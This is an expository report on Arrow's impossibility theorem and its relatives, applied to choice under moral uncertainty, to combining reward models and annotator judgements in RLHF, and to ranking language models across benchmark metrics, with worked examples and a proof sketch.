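# Arrow-style impossibility theorems for moral uncertainty and reward aggregation

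## What is being combined, and how much information it carries

Arrow-style impossibility theorems belong to social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many assessments of the same options into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the original theorem in 1951. He listed five conditions that a sensible method of combining rankings ought to meet and proved that no method meets all five when there are at least two people and at least three options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Other theorists have since proved many similar theorems with different conditions and kinds of output.

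Arrow wrote about voters and social welfare, but his proof assumes nothing about people except that each supplies a ranking, so it also applies to other sources of rankings. Philosophers encountered it when they asked what someone should do who is unsure which moral theory is right, and AI developers when they trained language models on the judgements of people who disagree. Both need an aggregation rule, a function that maps a list of assessments (a profile) to a single ranking, score or choice. Each source of assessments is an input, and the things it assesses are the options.

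Which theorem applies depends on what information the inputs contain. Two rankings contain much less information than two sets of scores in a common unit, and Arrow's result depends on that difference.

### Three kinds of input

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20 to spend on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about the nets but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her inputs are moral theories, each of which ranks or scores the two acts by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an act. She also has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that it is correct. MacAskill and colleagues look for a rule that combines the credences and the theories' assessments into one overall ranking.

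Reward models are another kind of input. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The developers train a separate function, the reward model, to predict those marks. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The developers then train the language model further to produce responses with higher numbers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation that a single number has to cover everything that makes a response good, and mentions scoring helpfulness, safety and accuracy separately as one remedy. A developer who does this, or who trains one reward model for each of several written principles, must then combine the scores, usually with mixing weights.

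Annotators are the easiest inputs to overlook, because a developer who trains only one reward model may not notice that it combines many people's judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This works tolerably when annotators mostly agree, but when they disagree about what good behaviour is, fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons settles the disagreement by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

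All three cases line up with an election.

| Election | Moral uncertainty | Several reward models | Pooled annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Moral theory | Reward model | Annotator |
| Vote weight | Credence | Mixing weight | Share of the data |
| Candidate | Act | Response to a prompt | Response to a prompt |
| Ballot | Ranking or scores by choiceworthiness | Scores | Choices between a few pairs |
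| Result | Overall ranking of the acts | Combined reward | One learned reward |

The entry "share of the data" follows from how training works. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that, with many annotators, the training objective averages contributions across the whole dataset. Someone who labelled a thousand pairs therefore has ten times the influence of someone who labelled a hundred, a weighting few people would defend in a voting system.

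The analogy with voters fits annotators less well than it fits theories. In an election the candidates are fixed and each voter can rank them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, stress that the possible responses are endless, that each annotator sees only a small sample of them, and that the resulting reward model has to score responses nobody has judged. Social choice theorists also generally assume that every voter supplies the same type of information, but under moral uncertainty Alice may have credence in one theory that only ranks acts and in another that also measures how much better one act is than another.

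### The ladder of information

Numbers can carry more than their author meant by them. The economist Amartya Sen dealt with this in 1970 by specifying which changes to the scores leave their information unchanged, and requiring an aggregation rule to give the same result before and after any such change. A small example shows what each assumption permits. Two inputs of equal weight score three options:

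| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the next table, Wᵢ stands for the scores of input i and φ for any strictly increasing function. If φ, a or b has a subscript, each input may have its own; otherwise all inputs share the same one. The multipliers a are positive. The conditions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reworded in this report's terms.

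| Information in the scores | Changes that leave it intact | What becomes meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Order only (ordinal) | φᵢ(Wᵢ) | Which option an input ranks higher |
| Interval scale, no comparability | aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ | Ratios of differences within one input |
| Comparable differences | aWᵢ + bᵢ | Ratios of differences across inputs |
| Comparable levels | φ(Wᵢ) | Whether one input's score exceeds another's |
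| Comparable differences and levels | aWᵢ + b | Both of these comparisons |
| Meaningful zero | φᵢ(Wᵢ), with φᵢ(0) = 0 | Whether a score is above or below zero |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | aWᵢ | Differences, levels and zero together |

If only the order of the scores counts, Input 1's scores could be replaced with 100, 5 and −1 without changing the result. The only information left is that Input 1 ranks A over B over C and Input 2 ranks them in reverse. A rule that treats the two inputs alike and the options alike must therefore tie A with C.

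On an interval scale, Input 1 also tells us that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. But without comparability, the inputs don't determine which option has the highest total, because anyone may multiply Input 2's scores by a positive number k. The scores as given add up to 9 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, but A wins only if k is below 1.5. B wins if k is between 1.5 and 6, and C wins if k is above 6.

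Comparable differences do settle the choice, because all inputs now share one multiplier and the sum always picks A. Adding 100 to Input 2 alone is still allowed, but it raises every total by 100 and so leaves the ranking unchanged. The same shift can change the result of a rule that compares levels, such as choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. That rule picks B in the original table (lowest scores 1, 3 and −1) and A after the shift (8, 5 and −1), so it needs comparable levels. Comparable levels alone don't support addition, because they allow taking the cube root of every score. The totals then become 3 for A and about 3.15 for B, and the sum picks B. Neither kind of comparability therefore implies the other.

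A meaningful zero is a further, separate kind of information. If zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable, one can count the inputs on which an option scores below zero and reject C on that basis, even if the two inputs cannot be compared in any other way.

Arrow's impossibility holds when the inputs are only rankings, and Sen showed that it still holds when they are interval scales that can't be compared with one another. Comparable differences, comparable levels or a meaningful zero would each allow rules that satisfy the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Whether moral theories and reward models can avoid the impossibility therefore depends largely on whether they have any of these.

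### Theories that only rank

Some moral theories seem to stop at order. The example in MacAskill and colleagues is Kant's ethics, on which murder is less choiceworthy than lying, and lying less choiceworthy than failing to aid someone in need. They see no sense, even roughly, in asking whether on Kant's view the step from murder to lying is larger than the step from lying to failing to aid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes a similar point: a Kantian sorts acts by whether they violate the Categorical Imperative, and doesn't issue verdicts like "ten times as wrong". Common-sense morality has gradations, but seldom puts sizes on them. (A theory can offer less still, if it leaves some pairs of acts unranked.)

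The usual way to measure how much better one option is than another on a moral theory is to look at how the theory ranks gambles. Suppose that, on some form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between saving two people and saving nobody. Then the step from saving nobody to saving one person must equal the step from saving one to saving two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method works in general if the ranking of gambles obeys certain axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Kant's ethics violates continuity. On a strict enough reading, any chance of committing murder, however slight, is worse than lying for certain, so no gamble between murder and failing to aid is exactly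 as bad as the lie. Theories built to fit common intuitions about risk tend to violate other axioms.

### Theories without a common unit

Two theories may both measure how much better one act is than another, but in units that can't be compared. When information permits, MacAskill and colleagues favour maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an act by one's credence in the theory, adding the results, and picking the act with the highest total. This only works if differences in score are comparable across theories. For example, a rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, so to apply the rule we need to know under which theory more is at stake. Rankings of gambles don't settle this, because they fix a theory's scores only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic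 comparisons.

The problem of setting an exchange rate between theories arises even when the theories are similar. Utilitarianism adds up wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. A prioritarian can be described either as a utilitarian with more concern for the badly off or as one with less concern for the well off. A natural repair is to fix the exchange rate using a judgment both theories share, such as that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one.

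MacAskill and colleagues test the idea on Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they receive a drug. They measure wellbeing in years of life, and the prioritarian takes the square root of each woman's total. If both women are 16, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, the utilitarian still adds 9, but the prioritarian adds √73 − √64, about 0.54, so the rate is roughly 16.5 to one. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.) The rate depends on the women's ages, so it can't be the rate between the theories. The example rules out this way of setting the rate, but another may exist. Still, if two such similar theories can't be compared, a comparison between Kant's theory and utilitarianism is unlikely to succeed.

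In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to support comparisons. For example, someone torn between valuing welfare alone and valuing welfare plus beauty can naturally count a unit of welfare the same under both theories, which puts them on one scale. There is no obvious way to apply this method to theories with less in common. A bolder proposal holds that all moral theories assign degrees on a single universal scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that the numbers may only be a convenient way to represent a ranking of gambles. It is also unclear what evidence could favour one of two theories that agreed on every ranking and differed only in scale.

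MacAskill and colleagues argue that if theories can't be compared, one needs a rule designed for that situation, so they let the rule vary with the information available. They think some sceptics give up too early in concluding that a person should ignore moral uncertainty or follow the most probable theory. Their approach seems right but incomplete, and it also means that one can't dismiss Arrow's theorem by pointing to richer scores. Theories may also differ in more than their units. Tarsney has argued that many don't fit a one-dimensional scale.

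### What a reward score measures

A reward model's output looks like the top of the ladder, a precise number for every response. How much of that number is information depends on how developers obtained it. Most of them rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about choices between two responses y and y′ to the same prompt:

P(an annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r is the reward. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that about 73% prefer y, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% do. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

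Only the difference r(y) − r(y′) appears in the formula, so adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that one constraint removes this ambiguity only if the comparisons link all the items into a connected network. Annotators in RLHF compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links one prompt to another, and each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. A trained reward model still scores responses to different prompts, but the comparisons don't justify treating the higher-scoring response as better.

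In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the gap between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other. Two such models share a unit in a narrow sense, since a gap of 1 predicts 73% agreement in both. The unit measures how consistently annotators agree, not the moral stakes. If 99% of annotators prefer the response that spells a word correctly, the gap is about 4.6. If they split 60 to 40 on a prompt about withdrawing treatment from a dying relative, the gap is about 0.4. The spelling gap is about eleven times as large because annotators agree more about spelling.

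Adjusting for noise afterwards cannot recover the stakes either. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) includes a temperature in the model, a parameter for how erratic the choices are, and shows that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. A strong concern expressed erratically and a mild one expressed steadily can therefore produce identical data. Somebody has to set the scale by convention, such as by making the weights sum to one.

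*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who may attend to only part of the difference between two responses and lean towards one of them by default. If neither the attention nor the defaults are constrained, any set of rewards can fit the observed probabilities, given suitable defaults. More comparisons of the same kind or a larger reward model won't help. This is a worst case, since a researcher may know something about annotators' habits, but that knowledge has to come from outside the comparisons.

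A person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes hasn't revealed which preference is stronger, but one could try to collect that information too. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses proxies for strength such as response time, since quicker answers often go with stronger preferences. In tests on synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83% as much data. Speed is unreliable for comparing different people because some annotators are slow at everything. The method therefore ranks response times only within groups where the signal means the same thing, such as a single annotator's answers.

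## Arrow's theorem, its proof, and what it says about moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager at a large sales company who has one vacancy and three applicants. Applicant A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with a strong CV. C is a young Black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason knows all this but isn't sure which of these facts matter morally, so he divides his credence among three theories.

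| Theory | Credence | Ground for the ranking | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | Compassion favours A; hiring purely as positive discrimination would be disrespectful | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | Only qualifications for the job count | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism | 40% | Only the benefit to society counts | C, A, B |

The theories only rank the applicants, but Jason can still compare two applicants at a time by adding up his credence in the theories that favor each one. Virtue theory and consequentialism both rank A above B, so A beats B by 70 to 30. B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so the comparisons form a cycle. Whomever Jason hires, he has at least 60% credence that a particular other applicant would have been better.

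The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They can also occur with more than three options. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of pairwise wins and losses can arise from some set of rankings, a result included in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021). Condorcet and his successors mostly studied the properties of particular voting methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow instead started from the properties and asked which methods have them.

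### The five conditions

Arrow's framework fixes the inputs and the options and lets the rankings vary, with ties allowed. Three options can then be ranked in 13 ways, so three theories can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, including Jason's.

The theorem states that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions in the table when there are at least three options and finitely many inputs. The last column uses only the order of each reward model's scores.

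| Condition | Exact requirement | For moral theories | For reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every profile of complete, transitive rankings | The rule works however the theories rank the applicants | The rule works however the models order the responses |
| Complete and transitive output | The result compares every two options; if x is at least as high as y, and y as z, then x is at least as high as z | The result never runs in a circle | The combined reward puts all the responses in one order |
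| Pareto condition | If every input ranks x strictly above y, so does the result | An applicant whom all the theories rank above another comes out above that one | A response that beats another on helpfulness, safety and accuracy gets the higher combined reward |
| IIA | If each input orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the result orders them the same way in both | The order of A and C depends only on how each theory orders A and C | Rescoring a third response never changes the order of the other two |
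| Non-dictatorship | No input is such that, in every profile, whenever it ranks x strictly above y, the result does too | No theory prevails in every possible disagreement | No single model, such as the safety model, prevails in every possible disagreement |

Jason's method of adding up credence pair by pair meets four of these and fails only the demand for a transitive output.

Arrow required unrestricted domain because people choose a rule before they know what the rankings will be. That reason also applies to moral theories, even though a theory doesn't change its mind as a voter might. If Jason learned that C had no other work options after all, each theory might rank the same three applicants differently. A reward model may likewise reorder the same responses after retraining. Unrestricted domain covers this kind of variation, in which the options stay fixed and the rankings change.

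IIA is easy to misread, partly because of Arrow's own illustration. He imagined a candidate who dies after the votes are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's ranking changes in that story; an option disappears. That is closer to contraction consistency, the requirement that an option chosen from a larger set is still chosen when unchosen options drop out. IIA compares two profiles over the same options. The word "irrelevant" can also mislead, because the options it describes may still be available. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, yet IIA forbids using voters' opinions of him to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush. Likewise, Jason may not use the theories' rankings of B to decide between A and C, although B has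 applied for the job.

Non-dictatorship, by contrast, is a weak condition. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to the annotators in RLHF and notes that a rule giving two annotators all the power would still satisfy it. Mishra concludes that a rule meeting the other conditions must give one annotator all the decision-making power. This is slightly too strong, because a dictator in Arrow's sense prevails only where it has a strict preference, and other inputs may still break its ties. Mishra's list of conditions also omits unrestricted domain. The theorem is false without it, because majority voting can meet all the other conditions when only certain profiles can occur.

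### The proof

The proof shows that if a rule meets the first four conditions, one input must be a dictator. It does this by tracking which groups of inputs can determine the result. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) uses this approach, which requires two definitions.

A group of inputs is *decisive* for x over y if the result ranks x above y whenever every member of the group does, however the other inputs rank them. It is *weakly decisive* for x over y if the result ranks x above y whenever every member does and all the other inputs rank y above x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the stronger notion to Arrow and the weaker one to Sen.

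Under IIA, a single profile is enough to show that a group is weakly decisive. Suppose that in one profile the group ranks x above y, every other input ranks y above x, and the result puts x above y. In any other profile where the inputs split the same way over x and y, IIA requires the result to put x above y again. The group is therefore weakly decisive for x over y.

**Step 1: a group that is weakly decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair.** Let a group be weakly decisive for A over B, and consider this profile:

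| Inputs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| The group | A, then B, then C |
| All others | B above both A and C, which may come in either order or tie |

Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule produces a ranking for these inputs. That ranking puts A above B, because the group is weakly decisive and ranks A above B while every other input ranks B above A. Every input ranks B above C, so the resulting ranking does too, by the Pareto condition. By transitivity, it also puts A above C.

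The table doesn't specify how the other inputs order A and C, and by IIA the result for that pair depends only on how the inputs order A and C. So the result puts A above C whenever the group does, however the other inputs order them, which makes the group decisive for A over C in the full sense.

A second profile shows that C can also replace A, the other member of the pair. Let the group rank C, then A, then B, and let all other inputs put A last, with B and C in any order. The output then ranks C above A by the Pareto condition and A above B by weak decisiveness, so it ranks C above B by transitivity. By IIA again, the group is decisive for C over B.

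Each argument replaces one option of the pair with a third. Repeating these swaps extends the group's decisiveness from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A and C over A. One more swap, from A over C back to A over B, makes the group fully decisive over the original pair. If there are more than three options, the same swaps extend its decisiveness to every other pair.

**Step 2: a decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.** Split the group into two parts, with at least one member in each, and consider this profile:

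| Inputs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A, B, C |
| Second part of the group | B, C, A |
| All others, if any | C, A, B |

These are the three rankings in Jason's case. Both parts of the group rank B above C, so the output does too. Since the output is complete, it must also compare A with C, which leaves two possibilities.

If the result puts A above C, the first part is weakly decisive for A over C, because every other input ranks C above A. By Step 1, the first part is then decisive over every pair.

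If the result doesn't rank A above C, then C ranks at least as high as A. B ranks above C, so by transitivity B also ranks above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so the second part is weakly decisive for that pair, and by Step 1 it is decisive over every pair.

**Step 3: one input is a dictator.** The Pareto condition makes the group of all inputs decisive. Whenever a decisive group is split in two, one of the parts is decisive. Because there are finitely many inputs, repeated splitting ends with a decisive group of one, and that input is a dictator. The theorem requires a finite number of inputs because the splitting might never end with infinitely many.

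Each condition is indispensable, because dropping any one of them makes some rule possible:

| Condition dropped | Where the proof fails | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The profiles in Steps 1 and 2 may never occur | Pairwise majority, on suitable profiles |
| Complete and transitive output | Two comparisons no longer imply a third, and A and C may stay unranked | Pairwise majority |
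| Pareto condition | Step 3 has no decisive group to start from, and Step 1 loses a comparison | One fixed ranking, whatever the inputs |
| IIA | The result in one profile no longer constrains the result in others | The Borda rule, which adds up points for position |
| Non-dictatorship | The proof goes through, and its conclusion is no longer a contradiction | Always following the same input |

Theorists have reused the method for AI systems. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves a version of Step 1 for rules that use only a sample of a population's preferences. In this version, a subpopulation is decisive if the probability that its preference prevails approaches 1 as the sample grows.

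### Why unequal credences are no escape

Arrow's theorem does not depend on equal votes, so it still applies even though Jason has more credence in consequentialism than in either rival. The extra 10 points do not break the deadlock.

Arrow's theorem already covers rules that weight their inputs unequally, because none of its five conditions requires equal treatment. Anonymity does require it, since under anonymity the result stays the same if the inputs exchange rankings. But anonymity is a condition of a different theorem, Kenneth May's 1952 result on majority voting between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice theory notes that weighted majority rules with unequal weights violate anonymity. That alone doesn't violate any of Arrow's conditions.

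With the credences fixed at 30, 30 and 40, a rule turns three rankings into one, so the theorem applies whatever formula the rule uses to combine these numbers. If the rule meets the other four conditions, one theory is the dictator at those credences, though a different theory may be the dictator at others. For example, the rule "follow the theory with the highest credence" makes consequentialism the dictator now, but would make virtue theory the dictator if some argument moved Jason's credences to 40, 30 and 30.

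Such a rule is dictatorial at each set of credences, even though no single theory prevails at all of them, and Jason has to decide with the credences he has. At 30, 30 and 40, when consequentialism ranks one applicant above another, the two rival theories can't change that order, although they hold 60% of his credence between them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the dictator is the most probable theory. Arrow's conditions don't connect the results at one set of credences with those at another, so a rule could meet the four conditions other than non-dictatorship and follow a theory with 30% credence.

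In the hiring case, MacAskill and colleagues think that C is clearly the right choice. The three rankings put each applicant once in each position, so the ranking with the most credence should win. Suppose Jason agrees and adopts the order C, A, B. Only consequentialism ranks C above B, so by IIA he must rank C above B in every profile where consequentialism alone does. Step 1 then makes consequentialism decisive over every pair.

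Now suppose Jason learns something new about the applicants that leads virtue theory and non-consequentialism both to rank them A, B, C, while consequentialism still ranks them C, A, B. The two theories that rank A first and C last together have 60% of his credence, and the third ranks A second. The symmetry that justified choosing C is gone, but the rule still requires him to hire C.

Jason still ends up with a dictator if he starts from the majorities. B beats C by 60 to 40 and C beats A by 70 to 30, so if he accepts both results, transitivity commits him to B over A. Only non-consequentialism ranks B over A, with 30% credence against 70%, so it becomes the dictator. If he instead accepts A over B and B over C, he is committed to A over C, and virtue theory becomes the dictator. The only results for his profile compatible with the first four conditions are the three theories' own rankings.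 Any other strict order would make two theories dictators, which is impossible, and a tie would contradict the dictator's ranking, since none of the three theories has ties here.

Replacing the credences with ten equal voters, three for each of the first two theories and four for consequentialism, doesn't avoid the theorem. Voters for the same theory always agree, so many profiles can't occur and the theorem doesn't apply directly to the ten voters. But it does apply to the three blocs, because their rankings are independent, so one bloc dictates.

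Credences do affect which condition a method violates. If one theory had more than half of Jason's credence, it would decide every pairwise comparison in which it ranked one option above the other. Adding up credence pair by pair would then violate non-dictatorship, and the output could cycle only among options that this theory ranked equal. With credences of 30, 30 and 40 percent, no theory has a majority, and the method violates transitivity instead.

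### How binding the conditions are for theories

The theorem rules out any method of answering questions like Jason's that meets all five conditions on every profile, but his decision could still have a right answer. In practice, it matters how well each condition can be justified when the inputs are theories, because some of the usual justifications are about people.

In politics, non-dictatorship protects citizens from having their wishes ignored. A theory has no wishes, so ignoring it does not wrong it. The case against letting one theory dictate has to rest on Jason's evidence instead. He thinks consequentialism is probably false, so a rule that always follows it ignores most of what he believes about morality. This argument is strong if his credence in consequentialism is 40% and weak if it is 98%. Whether it defeats a rule such as My Favourite Theory, which follows the most probable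 theory, needs a separate discussion.

IIA loses more of its support when the rankings come from moral theories instead of voters. One common defence of it is that voting methods that violate it give voters a reason to misreport their rankings, for example by putting a strong rival to their favourite last. MacAskill and colleagues reject this defence for moral uncertainty, because a theory can't misreport its ranking and the decision-maker already knows it. Annotators can misreport, so the defence still partly applies to reward models trained on their judgements. Arrow also argued that a society can't observe preferences over options that aren't available. But Jason can work out how a theory ranks an absent applicant as easily as a present one, and in any case B is available. IIA therefore has weaker support than the Pareto condition, which is hard to deny when every theory in which Jason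 has any credence agrees.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about human feedback for AI. They argue that when the inputs are rankings, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes means weakening IIA. This still leaves open which rule to use. In their example, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known methods each put a different option first. The Borda count gives C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, gives A, B, C. Ranked Pairs, which breaks a cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, gives B, C, A.

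## Checking whether the theorem applies to the case at hand

A method has to give up one of Arrow's conditions only if the theorem's premises hold for its inputs. Some of those premises are safe to assume for voters but doubtful for moral theories, reward models or annotators.

### Rankings that could not have been different

Arrow's proof repeatedly compares the result in one profile with the result in another. This works for voters, because anyone might have voted differently. But if we describe three acts completely, with all their circumstances and consequences, utilitarianism can rank them in only one way, because a theory that ranked them differently would not be utilitarianism. It is therefore unclear why Jason's rule should have to handle profiles that can't arise.

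Jason might learn new facts about the applicants, but that doesn't settle whether the theorem applies. On a strict view, hiring an applicant who has other work options is a different act from hiring the same person when they have none. New information then gives Jason new options rather than new rankings of the old ones.

Philosophers of science have debated the same objection as it applies to choosing between rival scientific theories. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) treated this choice as an election in which the voters are criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. Thomas Kuhn had held that scientists can weigh these criteria in many defensible ways and have no neutral way to pick one. But if Arrow's theorem applies, no way of weighing them is acceptable. Okasha thought the theorem does apply when the criteria only rank the theories, and he defended unrestricted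 domain by arguing that a rule should give an answer however the criteria rank the theories.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objected that this assumption is inappropriate. *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha 2015) presents the objection as being that some criteria are rigid. If Copernicus's astronomy is simpler than Ptolemy's, it could not have been less simple, just as a statistical model with two free parameters could not have had more than a model with five. Accuracy isn't rigid, because the data might have been different. Okasha accepted the point about domains. He also rejected an easy way around it, treating the options as labels that may stand for different theories in different profiles.

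Okasha didn't accept that the impossibility disappears. Arrow's proof doesn't need every profile, and theorists have found many smaller sets of profiles on which the impossibility still holds. Okasha could not say whether the simplest mixed case, with one rigid criterion and one free one, was among them. John Weymark settled part of the question for him by showing that if neither criterion has ties, some rules meet the remaining conditions, but among any three options, one criterion dictates the ranking of at least one pair.

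Such a rule is easy to construct. Suppose simplicity ranks A above B and B above C in every profile, while accuracy can rank them in any order. The rule puts A first and orders B and C by accuracy. It satisfies the Pareto condition and IIA, and neither criterion decides the ranking of every pair. But the rule puts A first even when A fits the data worst, so few scientists would want to use it.

Morreau also recognised that some variants of Arrow's theorem require only a "rich" domain, and found such domains in Toy Science, a miniature model of theories and criteria. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer Kassem (2026) still describes the application of Arrow's theorem to theory choice as debated.

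How much of this carries over to ethics depends on how finely the options are described. If they are types of act, such as lying and failing to aid, Kant's ranking is rigid while a utilitarian's varies with the circumstances, which is the mixed case. If they are completely described acts, every theory is rigid and only one profile exists. Arrow's conditions are then easy to meet. In Jason's profile, the order A, C, B satisfies all of them. The Pareto condition holds trivially because the theories are not unanimous on any pair. IIA also holds trivially because it compares different profiles, and there is only one. No theory is a dictator, since each ranks at least one pair differently from the result.

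### Impossibility with a single profile

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems that hold the profile fixed. Instead of comparing one pair of options across two profiles, they compare two pairs of options within one profile. The central condition is neutrality: if every input orders x and y the same way as it orders z and w, then the result must also order x and y the same way as z and w. Writing Rᵢ for "ranks at least as high as" according to input i, and R for the same relation in the result:

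If x Rᵢ y ⇔ z Rᵢ w and y Rᵢ x ⇔ w Rᵢ z for every i, then x R y ⇔ z R w.

The profile must also be varied enough. A common version of the theorem requires that, for every way the inputs could rank three options, the profile contains three options they rank that way. Given this variety, any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies neutrality and the Pareto condition has a dictator.

Suppose that in his hiring decision Jason adopts the order C, A, B, which ranks C above B although only consequentialism favours C. Neutrality then commits him to ranking one act above another whenever only consequentialism favours it. For example, he must rank a lie above the truth if only consequentialism favours the lie. Jason's other possible decisions can therefore replace the hypothetical rankings of the same three applicants that Arrow's proof would use. Because there is no end of possible acts, the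 required variety of cases is usually easy to find. It is missing if two of the theories never oppose each other, as with utilitarianism and a version of it that only adds a tie-breaker.

Should a rule for moral theories satisfy neutrality? The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the condition in 1977 with this example. Two people are selfish, and one has a hundred chocolates while the other has none. Suppose it would be better to move one chocolate from the first to the second. The first opposes this and the second favours it. The first also opposes moving all hundred and the second also favours it, so neutrality requires us to approve of that too.

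The example is a very strong objection to a rule that combines the preferences of selfish people, because it relies on a moral view about fair shares that neither person holds. It is a much weaker objection when the inputs are moral theories. Whatever Jason believes about fair shares should already be part of one of his theories, so he has no further moral view that would distinguish the two transfers.

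Neutrality is still open to doubt on two counts. It ignores stakes, so a pair of acts on which consequentialism sees a trivial difference counts the same as a pair on which it sees thousands of lives at risk. That is acceptable only if the theories provide nothing but an order. Neutrality also rules out any use of third options, as IIA does. The Borda rule violates it, because two pairs can divide the theories identically while one theory places ten other options between the members of the first pair and none between the members of the second. (Voting theorists use "neutrality" for a weaker condition too, which only forbids favouring an option because of its name. The Borda rule satisfies that one.)

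Someone who already rejects IIA can therefore reject neutrality for the same reason. But someone who accepts IIA probably can't avoid the theorem by rejecting its domain condition, since the natural reasons for judging a pair only by how the theories rank it apply to every pair. The same goes for reward models. A trained model's scores for given responses are as fixed as a theory's verdicts, but a developer who applies the same formula to every prompt, regardless of subject, treats each prompt as a separate profile.

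### Disagreements that follow a pattern

Some restrictions remove the impossibility. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. A profile is single-peaked if one can arrange the options along a line so that each input has a favourite and ranks options lower the further they lie from it on either side.

Suppose Alice can give nothing, £10 or £20 to the bed-net charity. She has 35% credence in a theory that favours giving nothing, 25% in one that favours £10 and 40% in one that favours £20, and each theory ranks amounts lower the further they are from the one it favours. Then £10 beats nothing by 65 to 35 and beats £20 by 60 to 40. In general, if the theories are ordered by the amount they favour, the amount favoured by the credence-weighted median theory beats every other amount. Against any smaller amount, it has the support of the median theory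 and all those that favour more. Against any larger amount, it has the support of the median theory and all those that favour less. Removing the winner leaves a profile that is still single-peaked, so the same argument identifies second place and each place after it. Black's theorem excludes ties by assuming an odd number of voters, and the corresponding assumption for credences is that no group of theories holds exactly half.

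With three options, the one in the middle of a suitable line can never come last in any input's ranking, so no such line exists if each option comes last for some input. This happens in Jason's case, where C comes last under virtue theory, A under non-consequentialism and B under consequentialism.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, look for such patterns in comparisons of language models. The inputs here are metrics such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and the options are the language models. Most of their data come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as run by the evaluation project HELM. On the Human Aging questions, the metrics rank two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 as follows:

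| Metric | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but GPT-4-0613 never comes last, and it beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics. But on Formal Logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, which is the same kind of cycle as Jason's. A search over sets of three models and three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

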